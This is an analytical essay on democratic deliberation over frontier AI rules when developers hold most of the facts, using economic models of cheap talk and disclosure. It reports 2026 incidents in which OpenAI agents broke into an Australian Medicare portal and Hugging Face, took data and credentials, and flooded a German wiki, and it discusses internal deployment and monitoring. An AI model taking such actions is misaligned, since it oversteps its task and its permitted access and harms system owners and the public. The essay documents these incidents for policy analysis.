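# Democratic deliberation over frontier AI rules when developers hold most of the information

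## What does democratic deliberation require?

Deliberative democracy is a political theory, and now also a set of practices, in which people who will live under a common rule decide on it as equals by exchanging reasons they are willing to weigh and be moved by. The political scientist Joseph Bessette coined the term around 1980, and the philosophers Jürgen Habermas, John Rawls and Joshua Cohen developed much of the early theory. Deliberation requires that participants have access to the facts they are arguing about, and many participants lack that access when the subject is advanced artificial intelligence.

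Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold most of the facts in question. A legislature that wants to regulate them starts from an information asymmetry, because they know relevant facts that it does not. It is also under public pressure. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly eight in ten Americans consider AI regulation urgent, but few agree on what should come first or whom to trust with the job. Colorado has already repealed and replaced its landmark AI law. Rose works at IBM and used to work at Meta, and his article is advocacy for more public consultation. Still, he describes a difficulty for anyone drafting rules in late 2026, since voters want binding law but trust neither the government nor the companies to get it right.

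### Counting, trading and reasoning

Suppose a town committee of seven has to set the wind speed at which a fair's big wheel must stop for safety. Three members favour 60 km/h, two favour 50 and two favour 40. If each member votes for a favourite and the option with the most votes wins, the limit is 60. If the committee compares the options in pairs, 50 wins. It beats 60 by four votes to three, because the two members who favour 40 prefer 50 to 60, and it beats 40 by five votes to two. The same preferences produce different limits depending on how they are counted, and neither method requires members to explain their preferences. Theorists call this way of making decisions aggregative democracy. It takes people's preferences as given and weights them equally.

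The members could also bargain. A member who favours 60 might promise to back a new road crossing if a colleague drops her demand for 40. The limit then depends on what each member had to trade rather than on the wind.

Now suppose someone asks the three supporters of 60 for their reasons. They answer that neighbouring towns use that figure. Another member points out that those towns put their wheels in sheltered valleys, whereas this one stands on a sea front where gusts run well above the average reading. One of the three changes his mind. Nobody has paid him to, and anyone who cared about the riders would take the reason seriously. He is showing reciprocity, the willingness to offer reasons others could accept and to change position in response to theirs.

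The committee will probably still vote. In 1998 the political scientist Adam Przeworski complained that theorists of deliberation wish voting away, and some of them do pass over it quickly. *Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues, 2018), the introduction to a standard handbook, treats talking and voting as opposed in concept but complementary in practice. Discussion helps people to understand the issue and their own interests, produces agreement where it can, and otherwise clarifies what the vote is about. It can also change the question that a voter answers. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes voting on a preference from voting on a judgment, where each member votes for what he or she thinks is good for the whole group. *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, by Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, also allows bargaining where the participants have justified its use by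 deliberation. The wheel committee might reasonably agree to bargain over how to split the cost of a new wind gauge, but refuse to bargain over the speed at which people get hurt.

### Cohen's ideal procedure

Cohen's *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989) gives the best-known account of what fair deliberation would involve. Cohen holds that a decision is legitimate if equals could reach a free and reasoned agreement on it. He describes an ideal procedure for reaching such agreement, with four conditions, as a model for real institutions to copy as far as they can.

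The participants are free in two respects. First, they regard themselves as bound only by the results of their deliberation and by the preconditions for it, so no earlier norm or authority settles the matter. The wheel committee would lack this freedom if the mayor had already promised the operator a limit of 60. Second, they suppose that they can act on the result, and they treat having reached it by deliberating as sufficient reason to comply. The committee would lack this freedom if everybody knew that the operator would ignore whatever limit it set.

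Democratic deliberation requires people to give reasons when they make, support or attack a proposal, and only those reasons decide what happens to it. Having votes or owning the thing under discussion does not count as a reason. Critics found this too close to an academic seminar, and Bächtiger and colleagues report that most theorists have since widened "reasons" to "relevant considerations", which can include personal testimony and storytelling. In a deliberation about a Ferris wheel, for example, a rider could describe hanging at the top in a gale, though others would still want to know how strong the wind was.

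Participants in democratic deliberation must be equal, both formally and substantively. Formal equality means that the rules let every participant make proposals, criticise them and have an equal say in the decision. Substantive equality, which is harder to achieve, means that the existing distribution of power and resources doesn't shape anyone's chances to contribute and carries no authority in the discussion. Jack Knight and James Johnson proposed equal opportunity for influence as a better standard than the "equal influence" some early theorists wrote of. Equal influence cannot be right, since a good argument ought to have more effect than a bad one. Under Knight and Johnson's standard, an engineer may sway a committee more than a grocer does, provided that the grocer had a fair chance to understand the engineer and answer her.

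The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues in *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma* that there is no comfortable answer to how much a society must equalise to give the grocer that chance. A weak criterion gives everyone the same general-purpose means, such as rights and a basic income, but leaves some people unable to use them well enough to take part as equals. A strong criterion is based on what people can effectively do, which brings in education, wealth and access to the media. But each of these is a contested value judgment, and making it a precondition removes it from the deliberation that was supposed to examine it. Cohen had hoped that deliberative democracy would end the dispute between fair procedures and right outcomes, but Peter argues that the dispute returns when people have to define "equal".

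Lastly, participants aim for agreement by looking for reasons that would persuade everyone who is committed to acting on the result. Cohen conceded that they may not find such reasons even under ideal conditions, in which case they vote under some form of majority rule. He thought the search still mattered, because people who have tried to persuade everyone are likely to vote differently from people who have not. Later theorists set a lower standard. Where interests really conflict, Bächtiger and colleagues count a clearer view of the conflict, or a fair compromise, as a success.

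### The public sphere and the legislature

Cohen's procedure is easiest to picture in one room. Habermas (1929–2026) offered the most influential account of how deliberation could work across a whole country. He separated two tracks. On the informal track, the public sphere, citizens, journalists, campaigners, churches and scientists argue about whatever they like, at no fixed time and with no duty to conclude. On the formal track, parliaments, courts and agencies turn opinion into binding decisions. *Transnational Discourses between Facts and Norms* explains that legal norms direct and limit discussion in formal institutions because those institutions carry political responsibility, while informal discussion has no such limits and spontaneously puts pressure on them. Habermas worked the scheme out in *Between Facts and Norms*, published in German in 1992, though the Stanford Encyclopedia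 of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces its outline to the end of his first major book, published in 1962.

This division of labour is attractive because it doesn't require seventy million people to deliberate in good order. People in the unruly track only need to notice problems, while those in the orderly track do the drafting. William Scheuerman objects that the arrangement is conservative, since it leaves decisions to the centre and gives civil society only indirect influence. Habermas (2006) himself made it conditional on media that run themselves independently of their social surroundings, and on audiences that can answer back to the elites who dominate the discussion.

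Both the formal and informal tracks depend on information, but the informal one is more vulnerable to a lack of it, because newspaper readers cannot summon witnesses as a parliament can. A danger that nobody outside a company knows about will not become a public issue until it has done some harm.

### Public reason, and theory for bad conditions

A rule about the wheel binds the operator and the riders whether or not they like it. Theorists therefore ask that it be justified by public reason, that is, by considerations that everyone bound by the rule can assess and accept as reasons. The idea goes back to Kant and earlier, and Rawls gave it its modern form. He contrasted it with the private reason of a particular group, such as a firm or a church. "A higher limit means more ticket sales" is a good reason inside the operator's company, but it gives a rider no ground for accepting the limit.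 "The bearings are safe up to 60" gives her one if it is true and if she, or somebody acting for her, can find out whether it is.

Public reason does not guarantee agreement. Honest people who reason well still disagree because of what Rawls called the burdens of judgment, which include conflicting evidence, vague concepts and different life experience. There is also a dispute about whether a reason can be public at all if the evidence for it is secret.

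Rawls also distinguished ideal from non-ideal theory. Ideal theory describes what a just society would look like if everyone complied with its rules and circumstances were favourable. Non-ideal theory addresses what to do when people do not comply and circumstances are poor. For deliberation, conditions are non-ideal when the equality, information or good faith that fair deliberation assumes is missing. Amartya Sen and Charles Mills, among others, have doubted that ideal theory helps anyone in non-ideal conditions. Bächtiger and colleagues defend the ideal as a guiding standard, and note that equal voting power is just as unattainable, since somebody always words the referendum question. Their defence seems fair, but a committee can use a standard to judge how far short it has fallen and still not know what to do next. The political scientist Archon Fung is among those who have tried to provide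 that guidance.

Deliberation can be poor and still count as deliberation. Gutmann and Thompson discuss the American debate before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Each side suspected that the other's reasons were a cover for partisan aims, and the government cut the argument short by going to war. Yet throughout the debate the government kept giving reasons, which its opponents continued to answer.

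Cohen addressed the problem of power in a later essay, which the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes at length in *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009). Cohen had earlier assumed away inequalities of power in order to describe what reasoning together is. In practice, he wrote, some rough balance of power may have to exist before the strong will listen, and threats or open conflict are sometimes the right response to people who refuse to reason in good faith. He denied that this turns deliberation back into bargaining. A mathematician may need an espresso before she can prove a theorem, he argued, but the coffee is not part of the proof. The analogy works only if the pressure stops once the talking begins. A company that joins the discussion under threat of a ban may keep bargaining while presenting its demands as reasons.

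### Three places to deliberate

Public discussion of rules for AI developers takes place mainly in three settings. The first is the legislature, where members hear witnesses, argue in committee and on the floor, and vote. A legislature can make binding rules and can usually compel testimony, and its members must consider their parties and elections. The second is the regulator's consultation, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, invites public comments, and then decides. Participation is almost perfectly equal in form, since every citizen may reply, but long technical replies require staff, which large companies have.

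The third setting is the mini-public, a body of citizens that hears evidence, deliberates and reports. Its members are usually chosen by stratified lottery, in which the organisers adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has documented hundreds of these bodies and a rise in their use since 2010. Rose lists several on AI, including one in Snohomish and one in Utah. A mini-public comes closer to Cohen's room than anything else in actual politics. Its usual weakness comes after it reports. Farrell thinks that some advocates of deliberative polling, a version in which organisers survey the participants before and after, naively assume that a considered consensus will have political force of its own.

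James Fishkin, who designed deliberative polling, puts access to reasonably accurate information first on his list of what good deliberation needs. Several of Cohen's four conditions depend on such information, although none of them lists it explicitly, so a shortage damages several conditions at once.

### Which conditions fail

Suppose the wheel's operator owns the only wind gauge on the sea front and keeps the only record of cracks in the frame. The committee's members still have formal equality, since each can speak, propose a limit and vote. But they lack substantive equality, because the operator's control of a resource determines who can make an informed contribution. An expert's greater influence was acceptable on the condition that others could test what she said, which they can no longer do without the operator's data.

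Reason-giving also fails. The operator can state a reason, "the frame is sound up to 60", and the members can repeat it to each other, but they can't weigh it and can only decide whether to trust the operator. Legislators are in the same position when a developer tells them its model has passed its safety tests but doesn't show them the tests.

The committee's deliberation is only partly free. Its members are not obliged to defer to the operator, but they can hardly assume they can act on a decision when only the operator would know whether anyone had obeyed it. Cohen saw a related difficulty with firms that can move their investment elsewhere at little cost, which he thought were unlikely to accept the discipline of reasoning with workers as equals about labour standards. A frontier developer that could shift its work to another jurisdiction could avoid that discipline in the same way.

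The seven can still aim for agreement, and they might even vote unanimously for 60. But this would not be Cohen's free and reasoned agreement among equals, since some of them might have refused had they seen the crack record. A majority vote would not help, because the voters would still not have seen that record. Making the operator hand over the records before the discussion starts is the obvious remedy, but it brings back Peter's dilemma in a practical form, because how much a company must reveal, and to whom, is one of the contested questions that the deliberation was meant to settle.

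## What do AI developers know that legislators and the public do not?

People need some idea of what information a developer holds before they can sensibly argue about how much it should reveal. An incident in Australia in 2026 put an unusual amount of this information on the record, because a company, a government and a parliament each produced an account of the incident.

### The Medicare portal

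Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI model entered the website where Services Australia publishes Medicare statistics and took data that the agency had not published. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and testing the model, which it did not intend to release and which lacked some of the safeguards on its public products. The model was working as an agent, so it could take actions on the internet by itself. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, using published figures. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

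Nobody noticed the Medicare breach at the time. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI began searching its older training and test runs for similar episodes. OpenAI's security team had made an internal record of the Medicare breach by 12 August, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company told Australia on 10 September, in an e-mail to a Services Australia mailbox for tip-offs from the public. The e-mail arrived at 2.42 am, and staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a weakness. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the e-mail.

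On 23 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to reporters in New York about the delay in disclosing the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that he wanted the investigation to examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Five days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The September e-mail had reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that let a user into a system, but the later statement, as IT-Online gives it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The review was still going on, so there may be an innocent explanation for the change, but a reader outside OpenAI can't tell which version is right.

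On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney. Sam Altman, who runs the company, had declined to appear (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Information Age reports that Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its e-mail. If he is right, the committee may have been able to question him about the breach only because OpenAI chose to send that e-mail.

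Kwon also said OpenAI had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it spoke to the affected organisations, though he now thought it better to warn them with partial information. Asked why nobody had gone to ministers, he said, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, that people had seen a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. The first reason has some basis, since the company's statement about credentials did change. But waiting also suited a company with bad news to deliver, and outsiders cannot tell caution from reluctance. Meanwhile, the weakness in the portal stayed open for another month.

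On 23 November the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. They show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. The documents came from the government, so they presumably don't include what OpenAI's employees said to one another between 12 August and 10 September.

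### What the companies hold

The Australian case was about an incident, but a legislator drafting a rule also needs other facts, most basically which unreleased models exist and what the company does with them. The public learned about one such model because it had attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI has written that an "internal-only research model", comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, was the main driver of the break-in.

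Developers also know what their tests found. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 because internal tests showed that it did not meet safety requirements and went beyond its instructions, according to *Tekoäly karkasi käsistä*, a Finnish news report by MTV Uutiset. The public learns from this why the release was cancelled, but a legislator writing a testing requirement would also want to know which tests the model failed, how often, and whether employees may still use it.

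Developers also know about incidents that reach the press late or not at all. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a wiki for German software developers that had previously received some 20 edits in ten years. OpenAI conceded the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company partly blamed the lack of a clear industry standard for reporting misalignment, its word for a model doing what its makers did not intend. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* notes that the company discussed the matter publicly only after a Reuters story.

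The cost of complying with a rule is harder to establish, since the company that would pay it usually supplies the estimate. Australia might, for example, want every developer to search its old records for intrusions. OpenAI says its own search covers around 50 petabytes of data, uses about 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. Information Age reports these figures without an independent check. A company fighting a rule has reason to quote a high number, and so does a company that wants to look diligent after an embarrassment. A smaller developer with fewer records would pay less, but nobody can work out how much less from OpenAI's total.

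Legislators also need to know which safer practices are feasible. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if one interacts with the internet in a way it should not. According to KBC, this had allowed the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. The company had taken 83 days to give a similar alert about the Medicare portal. If a legislator had proposed real-time monitoring in May, OpenAI could have called it impractical, and the legislator would have had little evidence to rebut that claim. Competitors can sometimes provide such evidence. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that his company would notify the authorities within days or sooner, so the committee at least learned that one developer thought a short deadline was workable.

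### Hidden, unread and unsought facts

Outsiders lack these facts for different reasons, and the reason affects what a rule can do about it. Some facts are known only inside the company, such as how many unreleased models it has and the results of tests it has not shared. A disclosure rule, which legally requires companies to reveal specified facts, is the natural way to make this information available.

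Outsiders already have other facts but can't interpret them. The wiki's edit history was public, and its moderators were deleting the agents' pages in June, months before the researchers rebuilt those pages and explained whose they were. The researchers also noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses connected with OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that they inferred OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents down, which is plausible, though only OpenAI could confirm it. The moderators needed someone with the time and skill to interpret the edit history, and perhaps a list of the addresses that OpenAI's agents use. A disclosure rule would have added little to the history itself.

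Some facts are unknown even to the developer because it has not looked for them. From 19 June until the review in August, OpenAI held the records of what its agent had done in the Medicare portal, but apparently no one there had read them. If a senator had asked in early July whether OpenAI's agents had entered any Australian government system, an honest witness could have said that the company knew of no such case. According to Pearlman, OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025, and records of anything earlier may never be read. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found nothing similar. How reassuring this is depends on how thorough the search was, which the committee could not check either.

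A duty to report known incidents does not cover incidents in records that developers have not read, and it may discourage developers from reading them. To cover those incidents, a rule has to require developers to search their records and specify how far back to search. Economists have studied when a listener can treat silence as a sign of bad news, but their simplest models assume that the silent party knows the facts, and a developer that has not read its records may not know them.

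### The circular problem of internal deployment

Internal deployment is an AI company's own use of a model, before or without public release, for tasks such as writing code and speeding up AI research. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examine how four sets of American and European rules, enacted or proposed in 2025, deal with the practice. They argue that internal use can be riskier than public use because employees often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let a model read private code or launch training runs, which no outside customer could do.

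A regulator normally begins by establishing that a company falls under the law, then demands information, checks compliance and enforces the rules. The first step is easy for a released model, because customers, journalists, researchers and rivals can all see the product. For an internal model, the regulator would have to know how much computing power was used to train it, what it can do and whether staff are using it. The company holds that information, and the regulator has no authority to demand it before showing that the law applies.

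Kwon and Casper illustrate this with a bill in the United States Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and the model itself from any covered developer. But officials can't send a request to a company unless they know it is covered, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of its duty to take part, and the department would find out only if an employee spoke up or the company released the model. In nuclear power, by contrast, government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in.

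Regulators already know that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train frontier models, and New York's law will require large developers to register, as Kwon and Casper point out. Regulators will therefore know to question these companies, but not which models to ask about. They would not even know to question a company that nobody is watching, such as a new laboratory with a lot of computing power and no product.

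Their claim that internal use produces no outside signals also needs some qualification after the summer of 2026. Internal models with internet access left traces on a German wiki and an Australian server. But those traces did not identify OpenAI to the machines' owners, and a model that only writes code inside the company would leave none.

### How much developers publish

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what companies choose to make public about their foundation models, large general-purpose models of the kind behind ChatGPT. The latest edition, published in December 2025, was still current when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it in October 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100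 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use after release. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much computing power the final training run took.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that developers scored an average of 40.69 out of 100 for transparency. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain nothing from a high one. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. Six developers, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

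The 2024 average was 58, and only some of the difference reflects a real loss of openness, though many reports present it as a collapse. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI, and AI21 Labs, one of the better performers, stopped disclosing training compute and energy figures it had given a year earlier. The researchers also rewrote the indicators and made several stricter, so the two averages do not measure quite the same thing. The change in co-operation is easier to interpret. In 2024, 74 per cent of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report on themselves, and in 2025 only 30 per cent did.

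The findings on testing probably matter most for legislators. Companies publish many evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but they seldom give enough detail for others to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions may score well without being able to do much else. People can therefore quote the published results as reasons without being able to weigh them, in the sense used in the previous section.

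The index scores each company on its flagship model, so readers would learn little from a high score about models the company keeps to itself. Those are the models about which outside information is most needed. The index also leaves out what developers tell governments in confidence. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also grades companies, but more on safety practice than on publication. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute gave no company better than a C+ and found that several were weakening earlier commitments.

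### Do developers really know so much more?

One could object that this exaggerates the companies' advantage. Governments and independent evaluators now test frontier models themselves. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) describes accidents during such tests, including one run by a British government institute. Public records have grown too, with the AI Incident Database listing 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Governments can also monitor their own networks. At the end of November 2026, Canada announced that it had detected what looked like AI-enabled hacking of its systems. Staff took some services offline to block it, according to AM800 CKLW's *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack* (2026). Services Australia's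 failure to notice a visitor was therefore not inevitable.

The second part of the objection is that developers don't understand their own models. The Australian record strongly supports this. OpenAI did not foresee what its agent would do, took nearly two months to find out, and then revised its description of what the agent had taken. It needs AI models to help it read other models' records. A legislature that assumed the company knew the answer and was withholding it would often be wrong.

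Still, even when a developer and the public both start out ignorant about a model, the developer can learn about it much sooner, and it decides when everyone else does. OpenAI had the June records, the model that produced them and the computing power to search them, so it could start whenever it chose, while nobody in Canberra could have started at all. Canada could see an intrusion on its own network, but it could not tell from a network log what instructions an agent was following or what its operator knew.

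Outside evaluators also depend on developers' permission. Most developers let outsiders reach a model only through a controlled connection and keep the training code private, which, as Help Net Security notes, limits how far an external team can reproduce results or test a system outside the developer's conditions. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. That is more access than most companies have given anyone. But Fortune reports that OpenAI set the terms, which limited the review to roughly the week of the breach and excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Even if the researchers were candid about that week, they could not tell a legislator whether it was typical.

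## When can a legislature believe what developers tell it?

A committee that cannot read a developer's records can still ask the developer what they contain. Economists have studied this kind of conversation since the early 1980s, usually with salesmen, company managers or lobbyists in mind. They can use their models to calculate precisely how much a listener can learn from someone who wants something from her, but the models rest on assumptions, several of which do not hold in AI policy.

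### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose a developer's witness tells a committee that her company's models are safe enough for light regulation. The committee cannot check this claim, and nothing happens to her if it is false. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an informed speaker can convey by cheap talk when the listener knows that their interests differ.

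Suppose a rule's leniency ranges from 0, the strictest rule under discussion, to 1, no rule at all. The facts about the developer's models justify some point on that scale. The developer knows the point, but the committee thinks every point equally likely. The committee wants to set the rule at the justified point, while the developer wants it more lenient by an amount b, which the committee knows. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and the point it wants.

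The developer can't simply report the true point. If the committee took its figures at face value, the developer would add b to them. The committee would learn to subtract b, the developer would add more, and exact figures would stop meaning anything. Vaguer statements can survive, because a developer that has to choose between a few broad categories can't exaggerate by just a little. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium, meaning every pattern of behaviour that neither side would gain by abandoning alone, takes this form. The scale divides into intervals, and the developer reveals only which interval contains the truth. The committee then sets the rule at the middle of that interval. (The published proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired without changing the theorem.)

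At each cut-off between two intervals the developer must be indifferent between the message below it and the message above it. In his MIT lecture notes, Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, reduces this condition to a simple rule for the cut-offs a₁, a₂ and so on:

aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ − aₙ₋₁ + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before. If there are N intervals and the first has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L must be positive, the number of distinguishable messages is at most the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b < 1.

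If b = 0.05, the expression is 0.6 for N = 3 and 1.2 for N = 4, so the developer can send three different messages. The first interval has length 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.13, and the other two have lengths of about 0.33 and 0.53. The cut-offs therefore fall near 0.13 and 0.47, and the committee sets the rule at about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. At the upper cut-off, a developer whose facts justify 0.47 would like a rule of 0.52, which is equally far from 0.30 and 0.73, as the cut-off requires.

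When a company says "we need strict rules", the committee learns that the truth lies in the bottom 13 per cent of the scale, whereas "light rules will do" covers more than half the scale. Reassuring claims are the vaguest because a company just below the cut-off between two categories is always tempted to claim the higher one. It resists only if that category is so broad that the committee would respond with a rule laxer than even the company wants.

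The table repeats the calculation for other values of b. The last column gives the committee's expected squared error after hearing the developer, as a share of the error with no testimony.

| Developer's bias, b | Distinguishable messages | Cut-offs | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

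So a slightly biased developer is well worth hearing, even if it can convey only three distinct messages. At a bias of 0.25, the committee might as well set the rule as if nobody had spoken. These figures are upper limits on how much the committee can learn, because there is always also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the developer talks at random and the committee ignores it. Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to expect the most informative equilibrium, and Wolitzky cites later work that gives this some formal support.

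The developer gains nothing on average from its bias, because the committee discounts for it. The average rule is 0.5 whether the bias b is 0.05 or 0.25, and the lost information hurts both sides. A developer would therefore want to bind itself in advance to tell the truth if it could, which is one reason a company might accept outside inspection voluntarily.

### How far cheap talk applies to AI companies

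The model depends on the developer wanting only a little more leniency than the facts justify. This might be true of a frontier developer that feared a disaster under weak rules would ruin its business. A developer that wanted the weakest possible rule regardless of the facts would always send whichever message produced that rule, so a committee could learn nothing from its messages about how strict the rule should be.

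Even then, the committee may learn something by asking a developer which of two equally expensive safeguards works better, instead of whether safeguards are necessary. Wolitzky describes a similar case, a result by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh about a seller who has two products and cares only about making a sale. The seller can credibly say which product is better because he earns the same from either. In their example, this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds, and the buyer gains too. Wolitzky is unsure how robust the result is, since a seller with even a slight preference for one product might simply name that one. The same worry applies to safeguards, because no two cost a company exactly the same.

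Legislatures can also get honest answers more easily about facts that come in large steps. If the facts could only justify a rule of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, a developer with b = 0.05 would report them honestly, because the truth would put the rule only 0.05 below what it wants, while claiming the next step up would put the rule 0.2 above. "Did the model leave its test environment?" is therefore a better question for a hearing than "How well do you control your models?"

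The conclusion about vague reassurance also has an exception. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) changes the model so that the speaker has to pay to learn the facts. A speaker who wants high figures can then be more precise about high recommendations than about low ones. This exception is relevant to developers because they have to spend money to find out what their models do.

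False testimony to a legislature can be an offence. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* deals with this kind of situation, in which a speaker can lie, but not without consequences. The penalty helps most with specific statements of fact, because a prosecutor could do little with a vague claim such as "our safeguards are robust".

### Why silence can count as bad news

A legislature has more reason to believe a developer that backs up its statements with information the legislature can verify. For example, an engineer can rerun the test behind a test log, or compare an access record with the one on somebody else's server. The developer can still withhold a bad log, but it can't pass it off as a good one.

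Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls this situation a persuasion game and gives a regulated firm facing a regulator as one example. His main case is a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman may report them exactly, vaguely or not at all, but never falsely. Milgrom showed that in equilibrium the buyer learns everything relevant to the purchase. Sanford Grossman had reached essentially the same result.

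The proof relies mostly on the fact that a rational buyer may overrate some products and underrate others, but can't overrate them on average. If he underrates a product, its salesman has the data to prove it and shows him. No products are then left underrated to balance any overrated ones, so none can be overrated either.

This happens through a process economists call unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets*, Smith's Stanford lecture notes, illustrates it with students who can choose whether to reveal their grades. Suppose instead that developers can choose whether to publish their safety test results, which are spread evenly from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest). If only developers with results above 0.9 publish at first, the silent ones average 0.45, and a legislature that knows this will treat each of them as a 0.45. Everyone between 0.45 and 0.9 now does better by publishing. The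 remaining silent developers average about 0.23, so those above 0.23 publish, and the process continues until only the developer with the worst result has nothing to gain by publishing.

The same suspicion applies to vague statements. Milgrom notes that a buyer told that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard might infer that it doesn't exceed it by much. A legislator told that a model stayed below a danger threshold could reasonably assume that it was only just below.

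Unravelling isn't automatic. If it were, AI companies would already publish nearly everything, but several in the transparency index don't disclose even the size of their models, which they certainly know. Size may not be clearly good or bad news, so readers may not know what to infer when a company withholds it. Companies may also withhold information because rivals can learn from a published architecture and attackers can learn from a detailed account of a security test.

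Smith's notes show how such a cost keeps the worst results hidden. Suppose that publishing costs the developer c, measured on the same scale as the test result, and that developers publish only results above a threshold T. A developer whose result is exactly T is indifferent between publishing, which earns it T − c, and staying silent, which earns it the silent developers' average of T/2, so T = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, the worst fifth of results stays hidden. A legislature can reduce the cost by letting a regulator read the results in confidence, though voters then have to trust the regulator.

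Milgrom's unravelling argument also requires an extremely sceptical listener. Legislators may not be that sceptical, and a busy public certainly isn't. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the argument to AI companies and their users. It concludes that a company can often increase usage with cues that make its product seem trustworthy, so it has little reason to supply evidence that users could check. The paper's argument is theoretical and concerns consumers, but a witness who can satisfy a committee by sounding candid likewise has little reason to supply evidence the committee could check.

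Finally, Milgrom assumed that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of results, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports only the most favourable ones. A hearing is similar, since a committee with two hours can absorb perhaps three test results. Suppose a model's results are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the company ran five tests, its best three will average about 0.67. If it ran 20, they will average about 0.90, though the model is no safer. A committee can correct for this selection if it knows how many tests the company ran. Otherwise, it can easily conclude that a model is safer when the company has only tested it more times. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the benchmark scores and "model cards" that developers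 publish voluntarily, which they can curate to highlight strengths and under-report risks.

### Developers that may not have looked

Milgrom left open what happens when the buyer can't verify how much data the salesman has. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used a simple version of this problem to explain why company managers often keep quiet about things, such as earnings forecasts, that they could reveal without harm to themselves. He proposed that a manager may have no information and no way to prove it. OpenAI was in this position before it read its records of the Medicare intrusion.

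Let q be the probability that a developer has not tested its model. If it has tested, the result is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The developer wants the legislature to think the model is as safe as possible, and it can publish a true result or say nothing. It will publish good results and hide those below some threshold T, which we want to find.

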